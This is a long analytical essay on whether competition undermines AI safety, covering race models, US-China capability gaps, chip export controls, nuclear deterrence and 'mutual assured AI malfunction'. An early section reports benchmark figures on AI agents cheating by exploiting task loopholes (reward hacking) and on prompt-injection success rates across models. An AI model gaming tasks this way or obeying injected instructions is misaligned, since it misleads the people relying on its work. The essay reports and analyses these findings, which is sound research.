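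OpenAI's willingness to let outsiders look for reasons to stop suggests that speed is not its overriding priority. But OpenAI also acknowledges that the assessments help it meet its commitments under an agreement with the White House, and to that extent they support the case for regulation. Companies that compete hard will accept scrutiny if a government presses them to, as one would expect if competition had been discouraging scrutiny.

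### One market, very different models

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published the best comparison of developers so far. Among other things, it measured how often AI agents cheat by exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* explains that a model that learns to cheat in training may carry the habit into more serious work.

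iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company, cheated 50.9% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. These companies compete for many of the same customers, yet the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so competition doesn't force every developer down to the same low standard.

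A company can also do badly on one test and well on another. Google, whose Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated so often, did best on a test in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material the AI reads. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for one of Nvidia's open models. Google faced the same rivals in both cases, so competition can't explain why its results differ so much.

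Competition could worsen every developer's results and still leave wide differences between them, just as halving the time for an exam could lower every student's mark and still leave a wide range. The comparison also measures how models behave, which depends on skill and money as well as effort. Several of the developers that did badly, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, are behind the leaders and have less to spend. They may be doing less safety work to catch up, or they may not know how to do better.

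Publishing such figures could change the competition. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes they will start a "race to the top", in which buyers reward the safer models. That could help reduce cheating, because customers can now look up the figures, but it is less promising for dangers that no public test measures well.

### Experiments with a race

Laboratory experiments can in principle isolate the effect of competition, but the first ones built around an AI race do so only partly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least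 five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of losing everything, but the risk applied only to the winner or to players who tied. It equaled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

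Players had a strong temptation to choose the unsafe option. In a nine-round race, the average length, each player earned 59 points if both always chose the safe option. If one player made a single unsafe choice and the other didn't respond, the first stood to win the whole prize and could expect about 99 points. This was true even with a maximum risk of 90%, because one unsafe round in nine brought only a 10% chance of losing the prize. But if both made the unsafe choice every time, each could expect about 7 points.

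Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who generally avoid risk would play more safely. They found neither effect. When they searched the data for other patterns, they found that for players who were level with their opponent and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had been unsafe in the previous round.

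The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. But this result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another, and it seems to reverse for players who had just made an unsafe choice. Researchers can also find patterns like this by chance when they analyze data in several ways.

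A more basic limitation is that everybody had a rival, so the experiment can show how people respond to a competitor's moves, but not whether they would have been safer alone. Earlier contest experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, varied the competition to some extent. Participants often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took nearly everything, though the results depended on the details.

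*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven AI models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game. People chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for the small GPT-5-nano to 83% for one version of Gemini, with two Claude models at 22% and 33%. The amount of risk taken therefore depended heavily on who was playing, even under identical rules and incentives.

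Pham and colleagues also simulated races with three to five competitors. Adding competitors had no consistent effect on safety, though Armstrong and colleagues would expect it to reduce safety. The effect of falling behind also varied. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the researchers told it that its company's boss liked taking risks, it chose the unsafe option more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%).

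These simulations deserve less weight than the experiment with people. Pham and colleagues tested whether one small, older model understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated the expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model that can't calculate its payoffs isn't responding to competition in any useful sense. The other models may have understood the game better, but a plausible series of moves doesn't prove that they did.

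### How large the effect is, and whether it applies to governments

Nobody can yet measure how much safety work competition prevents, but it seems to interfere most with long delays. OpenAI and Anthropic have been willing to take precautions that took days or weeks, or that required a fifth more computing power for some of their work. But Anthropic withdrew its promise of an open-ended pause that its rivals might not join. A company might need a long delay if it discovered that its next system was too dangerous to build, so the importance of this effect depends on how likely such a discovery is.

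Some of what restrained the companies is absent when states compete. OpenAI had customers who would have complained about a deceptive product, attorneys general who could sue it, and a White House that wanted outside assessments. A secret military programme has none of these. If its agents broke into a foreign company during a test, the public might never hear about it, and the programme would be unlikely to give outside evaluators such as METR access.

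Governments have some advantages too. They don't answer to investors, and they can afford to spend 20% more on computing if they think it necessary. Fewer of them compete at the frontier of AI, which should make them less likely to cut safety work, though their greater fear of losing has the opposite effect in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The same companies may well do the work anyway. If Washington hired OpenAI to build its most powerful system, the project would have the company's habits, good and bad, and whatever deadline the government set.

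The tendency to copy a rival's last unsafe move seems the experimental finding most likely to carry over to real AI competition, since it closely resembles Jervis's spiral. But the players could see exactly what their opponents had done, and some calmed down when they saw a safe choice. Washington and Beijing often can't see inside each other's laboratories, and a government that assumes the worst will respond as if its rival had made the unsafe choice every time.

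## Does a lead make AI development safer?

A developer with nobody close behind can delay a release for more testing and still finish first. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want an American lead partly for that reason. People who fear the race itself also expect developers to cut the most corners when rivals are close together, so both camps could support a plan to get well ahead and then use the time to be careful. The plan fails if the country in second place responds by taking bigger risks, or if the leader never slows down.

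### How much caution a lead buys

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives an exact answer under its own assumptions. In the version worked through earlier, nobody knew how capable anyone was, but Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which everyone knows. The other rules stay the same, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and a team with enmity e values its rival's success at 1 − e.

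Suppose that Arden is ahead of Brill by D and chooses a safety level of s. Brill can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − D. Its AI would then work with about that probability, so overtaking is worth s − D to Brill. Letting Arden win is worth (1 − e)s. Brill therefore stays behind as long as

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ D/e

Arden takes as much care as it can without tempting Brill to overtake. Its safety level is the smaller of D/e and 1, where 1 means complete safety.

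With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, Arden chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If Arden chose 0.5 instead, Brill could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, and Brill would prefer that to the 0.25 it would get from Arden's success. With a lead of 0.6, the lead divided by the enmity (D/e) is 1.2, so Arden can choose complete safety. Brill would have to cut its safety level to 0.4 to overtake, and it would prefer Arden's success, which is worth 0.5 to it.

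A given lead allows less caution when the competitors are more hostile to each other. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of only 0.6. A policy that increased the lead by half would not improve safety if it also increased enmity by half.

The lead in the model can be converted roughly into months. Complete safety reduces a team's capability by one unit, so D is the lead divided by the delay that complete safety would require. If that delay is a year, a seven-month lead gives a D of about 0.58, which is enough for complete safety at an enmity of 0.5. If the delay is three years, the same lead and enmity give a safety level of only 0.39. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe, so the lead required is also unknown.

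### Laggards that gamble

In that model the highest score always wins, so a laggard knows whether it can overtake the leader. Real laggards can get lucky, and can also wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes both possibilities in a model of two competing states and finds that a lead can be more dangerous than a tie.

In their model, a state's understanding of a technology grows by chance each period. The state can wait or deploy what it has. The most powerful version it can build is the riskiest, because it understands that version least. A state that has fully mastered the technology runs no risk. The first state to deploy successfully wins, and a disaster hurts both states.

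A state that is behind has no safer version to deploy instead. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, deploying carries an 11% risk of disaster for that state. Once it catches up, it can deploy an equally capable system with a 1% risk.

A simplified calculation shows when a developer that is behind will gamble anyway. Suppose Arden is behind and will certainly lose if it waits. Winning is worth 0 to it, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1. If it deploys now, it has a 29% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing without one. Compared with waiting, it gains 0.29e on average from the chance of winning and gives up 0.11(1 − e) from the chance of disaster. Deploying is better for Arden than waiting if e is above about 0.28, meaning that losing is more than about 28% as bad as a disaster. If its chance of winning is only 4%, e has to be above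 about 0.73.

A laggard therefore stays out of the race if it has little chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing. A laggard is dangerous when it is close enough to win and hates its rival enough to try. If that laggard catches up, the risk falls, because it can then compete with technology it understands. The leader may take more risks too, since a quick win would end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

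This is a problem for anyone who wants a moderate American lead. If Beijing sees American dominance as close to a disaster in itself, a lead might have to be very large before China gave up, and a smaller one could encourage it to gamble. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't be used to estimate how many months behind a frustrated rival would have to fall before giving up. Stafford and colleagues mention helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader get further ahead, but they think reducing enmity may be more effective, and doing so never raises the risk in their model.

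Better safety engineering can make a disaster more likely. In another example, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Just above that level, the laggard can stay out. A small safety improvement that lowers the risk of each attempt from just above 17% to just below it could therefore bring the laggard in and raise the overall risk.

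A lead also doesn't make the laggard's systems safe. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, but the loser of an AI race will also have been running powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model so that both sides' precautions matter. If they matter equally, enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own capability, each state's safety level is half what it would be if only the winner's precautions counted. Each state's caution then protects it from only half of the risk, and the state doesn't care about a disaster that would only spoil its rival's victory.

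### When rivals know where they stand

Governments can be wrong about who is ahead. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", apparently hoping to convince the Americans that they were beaten. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show how secrecy can make a race worse. Khrushchev's claim alarmed the Americans, but without proof it couldn't persuade them to give up.

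Openness can also be dangerous, because rivals who learn that they are nearly level each have reason to drop precautions to get in front. But if they learn that they are far apart, they compete less. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which effect is stronger depends on how much a small edge in performance improves the chance of winning. Openness is safer than secrecy when luck matters a lot, but it can be more dangerous when the slightest edge settles the result and enmity is high.

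In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the best score always wins, and the risk of disaster can depend heavily on what the teams know about their capabilities. For two teams whose capabilities vary between 0 and 2, with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. If neither knows even its own, the chance is zero because both choose complete safety. AI companies publish test scores every few weeks, so they can hardly return to that level of ignorance.

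Firms can still hide their newest models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that this makes it harder for two firms to both go slowly. A firm whose progress stays hidden until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds, so it gains more by breaking an understanding to go slowly. More openness would help with this, but it could also reveal that the rivals are tied. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger for the United States and China, and the answer probably depends on how much a few months' lead is worth.

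### How far ahead is the United States?

In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. CBS News reported that in September Trump told reporters the United States was leading "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people said two. In November Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. These figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

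Stanford HAI based its 2.7% figure on scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The scores resemble chess ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the best Chinese model, had 1,464. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point gap means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage gap means very little, because adding 500 points to every score would reduce it to 2.0% without changing any of the predicted preferences.

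Votes also show what people like in everyday use, which is a poor guide to what a model could do for an army or a spy agency. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that models may rank high on Arena partly because they have been adapted to the site. On a harder test, however, American and British evaluators jointly found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, did significantly worse on cyber tasks than the newest American models (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

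Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match each level American models reach. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. In the spring of 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. Judging by Arena votes they nearly did, but they have never been less than four months behind on Epoch's index.

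Such measures can also change quickly. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap on leading tests fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. One month's fall, just after a strong Chinese model appeared, doesn't mean that the gap will close by the autumn. Trump didn't say what he was measuring. He may have been boasting, or he may have been thinking of models that American companies have built but not released, which can't be included in public rankings.

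The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI computing power. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about fourteen times as much. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch worked this out largely from the size of the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. The comparison covers only these two sites, not all the chips in each country.

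Estimates of China's total AI computing power vary a lot. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates 4.6 million H100 equivalents for 2026, including chips that Chinese companies make, import, smuggle in or rent abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates 2.5 to 2.8 million. It also warns that raw counts are misleading, because many weak chips can't easily do the work of a few strong ones.

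### Copying the leader

The United States' lead in AI models looks surprisingly short given how many more chips it has. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI, and that this alone should put it about 13 months ahead. The actual lead is about six and a half months. The institute attributes the difference mainly to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation lets a developer that is behind learn from the results without running all the experiments that produced them.

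These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much chips affect the lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling of the American advantage lengthens the lead by the same amount, it adds a little over three months without distillation and about half that with it. Halving China's computing power would then lengthen the lead from six and a half months to about eight, while stopping distillation completely would lengthen it to 13. This calculation relies on one institute's estimates, and the relation may not hold for much larger gaps, but it suggests that a country trying to lengthen its lead should worry at least as much about distillation as about chips.

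Theft of a finished model's internal settings, or weights, would be worse for the leader than distillation, because the thief would get the model itself rather than an imitation of what it can do. The thief would still need enough chips to run it widely, but the leader would immediately lose its lead in knowledge. An American developer might spend six months carefully testing a model in secret while the Chinese government used a stolen copy for five of them. A leader therefore needs good security before it can safely spend time on anything else.

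A lead of six and a half months might allow a pause longer than that, though nobody has tried it, because a follower that copies the leader has less to copy when the leader slows down.

### Would the leader use the time?

Trump said in September that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found a similar reluctance among people in Washington who do want to slow down eventually. Several said stricter controls on China would make them more comfortable slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead was far enough. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible, to give democracies "breathing room", but this also doesn't specify how large a lead would be enough.

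Qian thinks the obstacle is partly psychological. Whenever Chinese models look weak, people point to China's electricity, data or engineers as a reason to expect a sudden recovery. Qian replies that electricity can't make up for missing chips, and that of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. If people keep finding new reasons to fear China, a longer lead won't make them feel safer, which is a serious problem for the plan to get ahead first. However, Qian's conversations are weak evidence about American policy.

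Competition between American companies could use up the lead even if everyone stopped worrying about China. In March 2026 Anthropic was 39 Arena points ahead of the best Chinese model but only 8 ahead of xAI, and four American companies were within 25 points of each other. A company that pauses for six months may still be ahead of China when it starts again, but it will probably have fallen behind American rivals. For Anthropic, the D in the safety formula is its lead over xAI, which on this measure is about a fifth of its lead over China. To be as careful in a race with xAI as in one with China, Anthropic would have to mind xAI's success only a fifth as much as China's. Anthropic may see it that way, but its investors may mind xAI's success more.

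Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that earn more as their technology advances but also risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In the model, competing firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would, and they often go further. A firm that can't quickly see that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for proof before stopping itself. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

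*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, reaches a more hopeful conclusion because the firms in its model can slow down and speed up again. When the danger is great enough, a selfish leader moves somewhat beyond what safety research can support, then pauses until either that research or its rival catches up. It lets its lead shrink on purpose because it would lose everything in a disaster. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year when both firms go at full speed, and that safety research can keep up with half that speed. Racing then adds about five percentage points a year to profit growth, so firms that are level do better by slowing to the pace of safety research if racing brings a steady risk of disaster above 5% a year.

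In the model, firms keep racing when the risk is low, and at intermediate levels of risk either racing or caution can last. The firms care only about their own profits, so they accept risks that the public might not. A government could correct for this by requiring all its companies to slow down together. American companies could then use their lead over China for safety work. Without such a rule, they may use much of it to develop their next releases.

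### Export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, mainly to preserve its lead, and the four views differ widely on that lead. Sellers need a licence, and since January 2026 Washington has been willing to consider applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, which are powerful but not the newest. According to ServerNews, exporters must show that the sales won't leave American customers short. Chinese buyers must set up procedures to comply with the controls, and independent testers in the United States must examine the chips.

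China also restricts the chip trade. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that Chinese regulators have told new data-centre projects that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. By late 2026, the US government could no longer assume that China would buy every chip it was allowed to.

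The controls seem to have held back Chinese chipmaking. China can't buy the most advanced chip-printing machines. The Center for a New American Security estimates that at SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, 26% of one type of advanced chip work properly, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Huawei's 2026 output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip quickly. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its expected domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

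The effect on Chinese models is less clear. Chinese companies get much of their computing power from foreign chips anyway, and the Institute for Progress expects American designs to provide about 65% of it in 2027. Much of that will come from chips rented in foreign data centres. The institute expects this rented capacity to grow from 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and wants the US government to restrict it.

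Controls may also have made China try harder. Huawei now plans to release a new training chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* concludes that decades of American restrictions have failed to slow Chinese technology, and notes that some analysts think they sped it up. It also acknowledges that nobody can know how China would have developed without them. The memory shortage is good evidence that the controls slowed chipmaking in the short run, but over ten years the push for self-reliance might matter more.

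People who fear falling behind mostly want tighter controls. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that even a 12-month lead would require stopping nearly all distillation or reducing China's computing power many times over.

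People who fear racing have reasons both to support and to oppose the controls. The controls reduce the number of developers who can compete at the frontier, and a longer lead could give the leader time to be careful. But The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow China could disrupt progress towards a global framework for AI safety and lead to conflict. In the formula, the controls may raise enmity (e) as well as the lead (D). If halving China's computing power lengthened the lead by a quarter and raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.75, the safety level wouldn't change. People who fear racing should therefore support the controls only if the United States commits to using the extra months for safety, and nothing Trump has said suggests that it will.

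Sceptics would ask what the controls are meant to prevent. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. Chan (2026) describes a strategy that runs from chips to applications. If Chan is right, a few months' delay at the frontier may have little effect on what China wants most from AI, though a chip shortage would also make it harder to put AI into factories and offices.

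People who fear the shift in power worry about timing, because controls that work for only a limited time can make both sides impatient. If Chinese leaders believe that AI will soon decide the balance of power and that the controls will keep them behind until then, they have a reason to act before the gap grows. American leaders could similarly want to act before their lead shrinks. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, so Washington may see the years before then as its best chance to use its advantage.

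Taiwan makes this worse. TSMC's factories there make the chips on which the American lead depends. When Chinese companies could also buy the best of those chips, a war that destroyed the factories would have cut off both countries' supply. Now that American export controls restrict those sales, China would lose less of its supply, while the United States would still lose most of its own. This doesn't make an invasion likely. China would still risk a war with the United States, and its reasons for wanting Taiwan and for holding back long predate AI. But the controls weaken one of the reasons to hold back, and weaken it further as the American lead in chips becomes more valuable.

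## Could AI shift power enough to provoke an attack?

China wanted Taiwan long before anyone worried about AI, so an attack on Taiwan would not necessarily be a response to AI. For AI itself to cause a war, a government would have to believe that a rival's progress threatened its independence and that attacking now would be less dangerous than waiting. Nuclear weapons make both beliefs less plausible. A country that can destroy its enemies' cities is hard to subjugate, so it has less to fear from a rival's AI, and attacking such a country is enormously risky.

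### Can AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Fearon argues in detail that AI can't shift power enough to provoke an attack, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could harm the enemy's civilians at will. A nuclear power can destroy cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

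Fearon compares an old-fashioned war between great powers to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can win. AI could make a country much stronger without improving its position in such a crisis. To avoid this contest over risk, the country would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop practically all of them from arriving.

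AI might find submarines and truck-mounted missiles by combining data from thousands of sensors. Suppose that Brill has 100 nuclear weapons, and that AI gives Arden a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, Arden has only a 37% chance of destroying them all, and one weapon survives on average. Even at 99.9% for each weapon, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one survives to hit a city.

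Fearon doubts that Arden could know such odds. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, nobody can rehearse the attack, and a simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions. Edward Geist, whose book Fearon draws on, argues that combining the sensor data may be too hard for any computer, and Brill could make it harder with decoys. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, nuclear powers could move them to inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

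Near-perfect missile defence looks no easier. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and no AI can predict a course chosen at random and in secret. Nuclear bombs can also be delivered without missiles. A country that could no longer get its missiles through might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Worries about American missile defences are one reason Russia has worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

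Cyberattacks are a more serious threat now than when Fearon wrote in September 2025, before models such as Mythos Preview. Fearon would isolate nuclear command systems from other networks more strictly and back up encryption with printed tables of random codes. An attack that cut Brill's generals off from their missiles would probably work only temporarily, so Arden would still have to destroy the missiles or overthrow Brill's government before the generals regained control. Fearon offers no defense against AI that can brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, but he isn't sure nuclear war would be among the five biggest problems in a world with such AI.

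A country might instead use AI to outgrow the rest of the world, but the United States is vastly richer than North Korea and still can't safely invade it. Wealth and better weapons matter more when neither side's survival is at stake. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. AI could therefore be very important in a war over Taiwan even if it never put China or the United States at the other's mercy.

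An article in AI Frontiers argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. The argument depends less on any particular superweapon than on the state's ability to develop and field breakthroughs faster than everyone else. This is a reasonable worry about Fearon's countermeasures, which take time to build. A country that kept inventing new methods of attack might find a weakness before its rival could fix it. But the defender needs only one working way to deliver a bomb, so the attacker has to block them all. Fearon is probably right that a determined nuclear power could keep its deterrent in the long run, but he is less convincing about the period when it would be catching up.

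That period could be dangerous even if nobody gained a decisive advantage. Fearon admits that countermeasures also bring risks. For example, a missile that takes no instructions after launch is safe from hackers but can't be recalled. He thinks a leader is unlikely to launch a planned first strike just because AI has improved the odds. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

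*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on whether the loser of an AI race could still retaliate. A simplified version of its comparison starts with a nuclear standoff. Suppose that a first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy, and that success would be worth V and retaliation would cost D. A country that would otherwise stay at peace gains from striking only if

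πV > (1 − π)D

If the strike has an even chance of success, V has to be larger than D. If the chance is 90%, V only has to be more than a ninth of D. In both cases, more destructive weapons make a strike less attractive.

In the paper's AGI race, the first country to succeed dominates the other completely, and the loser can't retaliate. Waiting doesn't make a disaster any less likely or less harmful, because the rival will go ahead anyway, so even the prospect of a terrible disaster doesn't make either country more careful. If Fearon is right, though, the loser still has its nuclear weapons, and the winner still has to worry about D.

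### When would a government attack?

Chinese leaders might not believe Fearon, even if he is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends more on what leaders expect AI to do than on what it can do.

In a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash identified four things a government would consider before a preventive attack. Anthropic's Jack Clark lists them in his newsletter, Import AI, as the kind of shift in power the government expects, how well an attack would work, what the government could lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. Burdette and Demelash find an attack most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect fast change and a lasting lead for the first country to develop AGI.

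A rough calculation shows how these considerations combine. Let p be the chance that Brill would use its AI to subjugate Arden, and q the chance that an attack would prevent this. Let w be the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and n the number of times worse that nuclear war would be than subjugation. Arden gains from attacking if

pq > wn

Suppose that Arden considers nuclear war twice as bad as subjugation, so n is 2:

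| Chance of subjugation without an attack | Chance that an attack prevents it | Arden attacks if the risk of nuclear war is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | below 20% |
| 50% | 30% | below 7.5% |
| 10% | 30% | below 1.5% |

Both the expected shift in power and the rival's hostility affect p. Arden has less reason to attack if a stronger Brill would leave it alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States might prevent an attack by making rivals somewhat more confident that it wouldn't trample them, even if some doubts about its intentions remained. In the example, halving p also halves the risk of nuclear war that Arden would accept.

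An attack on an AI programme also seems unlikely to work for long. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. Missiles could destroy data centres, but the engineers would still know how to build the system, and their government would have strong reason to rebuild it somewhere safer. Sabotage might delay the programme by months, which would help only if the attacker could use that time to catch up or negotiate.

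An attack could lead to nuclear war, which is a strong reason to expect restraint between the United States and China. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

China's leaders may also see little need to prevent an American lead. Mueller suggests they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Bombing American laboratories would interrupt the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

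These reasons for restraint fit Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely, and that a country is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A country that already had AGI would know how much power it brought and might have better cyberweapons to stop others. Both p and q could therefore be higher for that country than for one that is behind and has to guess how much power AGI would bring.

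Clark noted that policymakers need to understand how powerful AI could become, but that the study suggests those convinced it will be decisive are also more likely to consider an attack. A warning about falling behind therefore makes those who believe it slightly more willing to consider war.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is. *Demonstrating Restraint* puts Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the high end of the range, far above Burdette and Demelash. Even so, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, rather than try to make sabotage unthinkable.

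### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If a country tried to get superintelligence for itself alone, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by secretly spoiling the model's training, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. Because every government would expect this, none would try. The three also want to keep advanced AI chips away from terrorists and to keep the United States competitive, but their plan depends on the threat of sabotage.

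Deterrence would appeal both to people who fear the race and to people who fear the shift in power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to AGI, think it deserves further scrutiny because it might halt progress beyond the frontier, at least for a time, and prevent a race.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank), separates the argument into three claims: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, it would therefore resort to sabotage, and the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. All three have to be true for MAIM to stop an American project, so someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole argument about 51%. Fearon's case weakens the first claim, because if China trusted its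 nuclear deterrent, it wouldn't expect to lose nearly all its power.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, and Mazarr later restated the objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The three don't find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that spies could tell how far a rival's AI had advanced, or that anyone could say which advance should trigger an attack. And a country that finished its superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to prevent the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry.

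Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War gets the logic backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side's missiles could survive an attack, so neither side gained by striking first. Under MAIM, each side's AI projects have to remain vulnerable, and each government has to stay ready to strike them. Rehman and colleagues feared that this would become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with both governments studying each other's laboratories for signs that it was time to strike.

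Supporters have partial answers. A saboteur doesn't need to hit hundreds of buildings to ruin one training run, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang stress that sabotage would be easier than building the system. But a small act of sabotage may cause only a small delay, so the saboteur would have to keep finding new ways in. Deterrence may also work without a clear trigger. Mueller himself notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that an explicit red line lets an opponent safely go right up to it, while a vaguer threat may keep the opponent further away. But a government can cross a vague line without knowing it.

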